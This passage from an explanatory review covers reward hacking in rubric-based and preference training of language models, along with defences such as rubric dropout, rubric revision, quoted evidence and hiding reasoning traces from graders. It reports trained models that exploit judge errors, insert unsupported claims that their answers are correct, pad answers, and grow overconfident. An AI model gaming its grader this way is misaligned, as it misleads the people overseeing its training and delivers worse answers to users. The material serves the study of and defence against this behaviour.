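Perplexity can also miss smaller differences. In *PreDiff-LM* (2026), text from a new diffusion model had a perplexity of 28.7, and text from GPT-2 Medium had 28.9. But the new model's text repeated four-token sequences more often (1.2% compared with 0.8%), and the model scored lower on all four language tasks. On predicting the last word of a passage, for example, it scored 49.5 and GPT-2 Medium scored 55.4.

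### Longer answers from preference training

Length was an early example of the same problem in training. In preference training, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people choose the longer output somewhat more often, the reward model can learn to favour length itself.

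Lamparth and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, as evidence that learned rewards correlated with length and that the trained models became wordy. The problem also appeared with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A complete answer often needs more words, so some of the extra length may have been useful, and a reward model can't easily separate length from quality.

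The rise and fall in the four-output example also has a precedent. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing in 2023 that when a language model trains against a learned reward model, its quality on a better measure rises and then falls.

### Rubric scores that keep rising after quality peaks

Many developers now train on rubric scores for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice. A judge model decides which criteria an output meets, and the reward is

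reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In the usual method, the model writes several outputs for each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

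In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

Sonnet, the stronger judge, has biases too, but a constant difference in strictness can't explain why its score fell while the other score rose. Sonnet could be biased against the style the model adopted, but the placeholder lists suggest that the answers got worse.

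Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used a different check and found a discrepancy of similar size. They first trained a model to imitate a teacher model's answers to science questions, then trained it on rubric scores. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its outputs for containing mentions of the rubric or favourable descriptions of the output itself, such as a claim that it was correct. When the same judge regraded the flagged outputs with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

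About half of the original score therefore depended on the judge accepting claims without the required content. In one example, an output that only described a derivation received full marks, while another model's output with formulas received 0.648. The teacher may have contributed, because it had seen the rubric and was told to maximize the score. Its answers could have included claims of success that the smaller model copied and training then reinforced.

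### Judge errors and incomplete rubrics

A bad answer can get a high rubric score because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. If a rubric for the question about primes has the criterion "gives a value of n for which the result is composite", a judge that credits Answer B, the false proof, with meeting it has misapplied the criterion. But suppose the rubric has four different criteria: names a method, defines its notation, works out the first case and states a conclusion. Answer B meets all four and scores 100%, while the correct Answer A meets only the last and scores 25%, even though the judge has applied every criterion correctly.

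Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the outputs with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% of each.

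With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers also looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science questions.

Part of this growth may reflect only slower progress. If the judge makes random mistakes at a constant rate and the model stops improving, mistakes will make up a growing share of the new credits. The continuing rise in the training score is better evidence that the model was learning to exploit the judge's errors.

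These errors were of three general kinds, about equally common. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed the answer had stated something it hadn't, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with proofs, where a grader gave points to wrong arguments that had the expected structure.

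Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the rubrics were incomplete by comparing the original model with the medical model trained under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated five qualities on scales from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

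The contents of the rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or whether the answer avoids something undesirable. Training raised the share of "include" criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers got longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

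Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline, and did not report which model's answers human readers preferred. When the panel judged without a rubric, its preference could partly have reflected a dislike of long answers. But the panel also found the trained model less accurate, and the increase in incorrect claims supports that finding.

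### Stronger judges and stopping early

A stronger training judge helped in every comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues. The share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The loss in overall quality, judged without a rubric, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The original model still won most comparisons in both fields, as one would expect if the rubrics were incomplete.

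The drawback is that Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and the judge has to grade every output the model writes during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues used Sonnet only for periodic checks.

Such checks can show when to stop training. In the science experiment, the best version of the model scored 67.5%, compared with an average of 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. Noise probably inflates the best of 30 scores slightly, but it could hardly explain a difference this large by itself. Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't remove the bias, and it also prevents any real improvement that further training might have brought.

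Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning signal that doesn't need an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with the rubric and without it. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model had absorbed the rubric's criteria. Within each run, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score was still rising at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop. But the signal can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it only measures how closely the model's behavior without the rubric matches its behavior with it.

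### Length control and bias substitution

The obvious correction for wordy answers is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this in May 2026 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a widely used kind of reward model. The training score was

score = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

The experiment used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the largest (λ = 8).

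| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model became less accurate on open questions and more confident, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the decline. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on open questions stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

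Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because removing the advantage of length moved the pressure to another feature. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedges such as "this may depend on", which take up words, and that reward models often favour the more confident answers that remain. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the penalty may also have cut words that the model needed to work out an answer.

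They also prove that no test on a fixed collection of outputs can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moves the bias or lowers quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every output. The result of training depends on which outputs a model tends to write, so the same corrected score can affect two models differently. A correction can instead be tested by training a model on the corrected score, or at least using the score to select from its outputs, and then checking the new outputs for changes in correctness, length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show success.

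Testing on pooled outputs can mislead. One published correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it made four of the five reward models favour shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one.

Adjusting for length only when comparing finished models is safer, because the adjustment then has no effect on training. AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, has a version that adjusts statistically for length but not for other biases. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a case where this adjustment reversed the ranking of two training methods. The first method's win rate fell from 40.0% to 31.9%, while the second's fell from 39.6% to 33.6%.

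### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues proposed a less resource-intensive defence that ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. With ten criteria and a 50% dropout rate, five count at one step and a different five may count at the next. All outputs for the same prompt at the same step get the same five, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while a generally better answer tends to score well whichever criteria remain.

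The table gives the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Dropout rate | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. At the higher dropout rate, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout to the end, so dropout works better as an addition to periodic checks than as a replacement for them.

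The method needs no extra judge calls and takes one line of code. Too much dropout removes useful criteria, and at a rate of 60% the medical score late in training was half a point lower than with no dropout. The best rate also varied between models and subjects. With one run per setting, the differences of a point or two in medicine could be due to chance, but the gain in science is more convincing.

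Rubrics often repeat the same requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all require clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which raises that chance to 50%. Grouped dropout did better than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate good outputs from bad ones had the opposite effect, with a late medical score of 27.0. That method may focus training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

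### Better rubrics and quoted evidence

Dropout leaves the content of the rubric unchanged, so it can't add a missing criterion. *Rubric Armor* tries to find missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a seriously flawed answer that meets every criterion. A judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the flaw is real and serious, and another model then revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

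For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. With rubrics written in a single step, the better answer won 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. With the revised rubrics it won 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria barely changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

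The method needs many model calls for each question, but only once, before training. If the judge wrongly confirms a flaw, the revised rubric may penalize good answers. The process can also fix only the gaps that the attacking model finds, and a model in training might find others.

Another correction targets judge error. Wang, Shi and colleagues required the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion about content, and checked that the quotation appeared in the output. An output earned no credit just for claiming to be correct. This makes it harder for a judge to credit content that isn't there, but the quoted passage can still be false. For example, a judge could quote a sentence from Answer B as justification for the answer's conclusion, even though that sentence is the error in the proof.

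The researchers used quoted evidence only to evaluate finished models, so their results don't show whether training a model with this stricter judge would expose a new weakness in the judge. Finding and checking quotations also takes extra computation for every output.

### Keeping reasoning traces out of grading

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes another precaution, hiding a model's reasoning traces from the graders used in training. If graders could see the traces, training might reward traces that merely look careful or harmless. A model could then learn to write such traces regardless of how it reached its answer. Traces may already not reflect how a model reached its answer, and this training would make them less useful for detecting bad behaviour.

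With this precaution, the grader sees only the final answer, so it can't penalize a correct answer reached by faulty steps. Training also still puts some pressure on the traces, because any kind of trace that tends to lead to high-scoring answers will become more common even if no grader sees it.

### Training that improved the outputs

Training on these scores can also improve a model, at least as measured by judges and rubrics not used in that training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests with their revised rubrics. A judge that did not have the training rubrics then compared the models' answers with those of a reference model. The table shows the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

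| Model | Before training | Rubrics written in one step | Revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

All three models improved even with the simpler rubrics. With the revised rubrics, they also improved on difficult HealthBench questions, whose criteria were written by physicians and not used in training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average rose from 28.9 to 32.2.

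These results seem to conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose judges preferred the original model when they had no rubric. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. With 128 requests per step and three passes through the data, the models in *Rubric Armor* had only about 47 training steps, while the scores in *Rubric Dropout* peaked after 200 or more. Steps aren't equivalent across studies, but the gains in *Rubric Armor* may come from the early phase of training, when quality and score rise together. The final judge, GPT-4.1, may also share biases with the closely related GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training.

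Wang, Shi and colleagues obtained gains that persisted in a longer run and under stricter grading. Before training a smaller model on rubric scores, they trained it to match a larger teacher model's probabilities for each next token as it wrote its own answers, rather than to copy whole answers. Only the teacher was given the rubric. After 600 steps of training on rubric scores, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the smaller model's science outputs, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

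When grading used quoted evidence, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.673 on HealthBench, compared with 0.583 for training on rubric scores alone and 0.607 for imitation followed by training on rubric scores. The method requires a stronger teacher and extra computation. Its gains are good evidence that the outputs met more of the rubrics' criteria. However, the study did not include a comparison without a rubric, which is the test that the model in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment failed.
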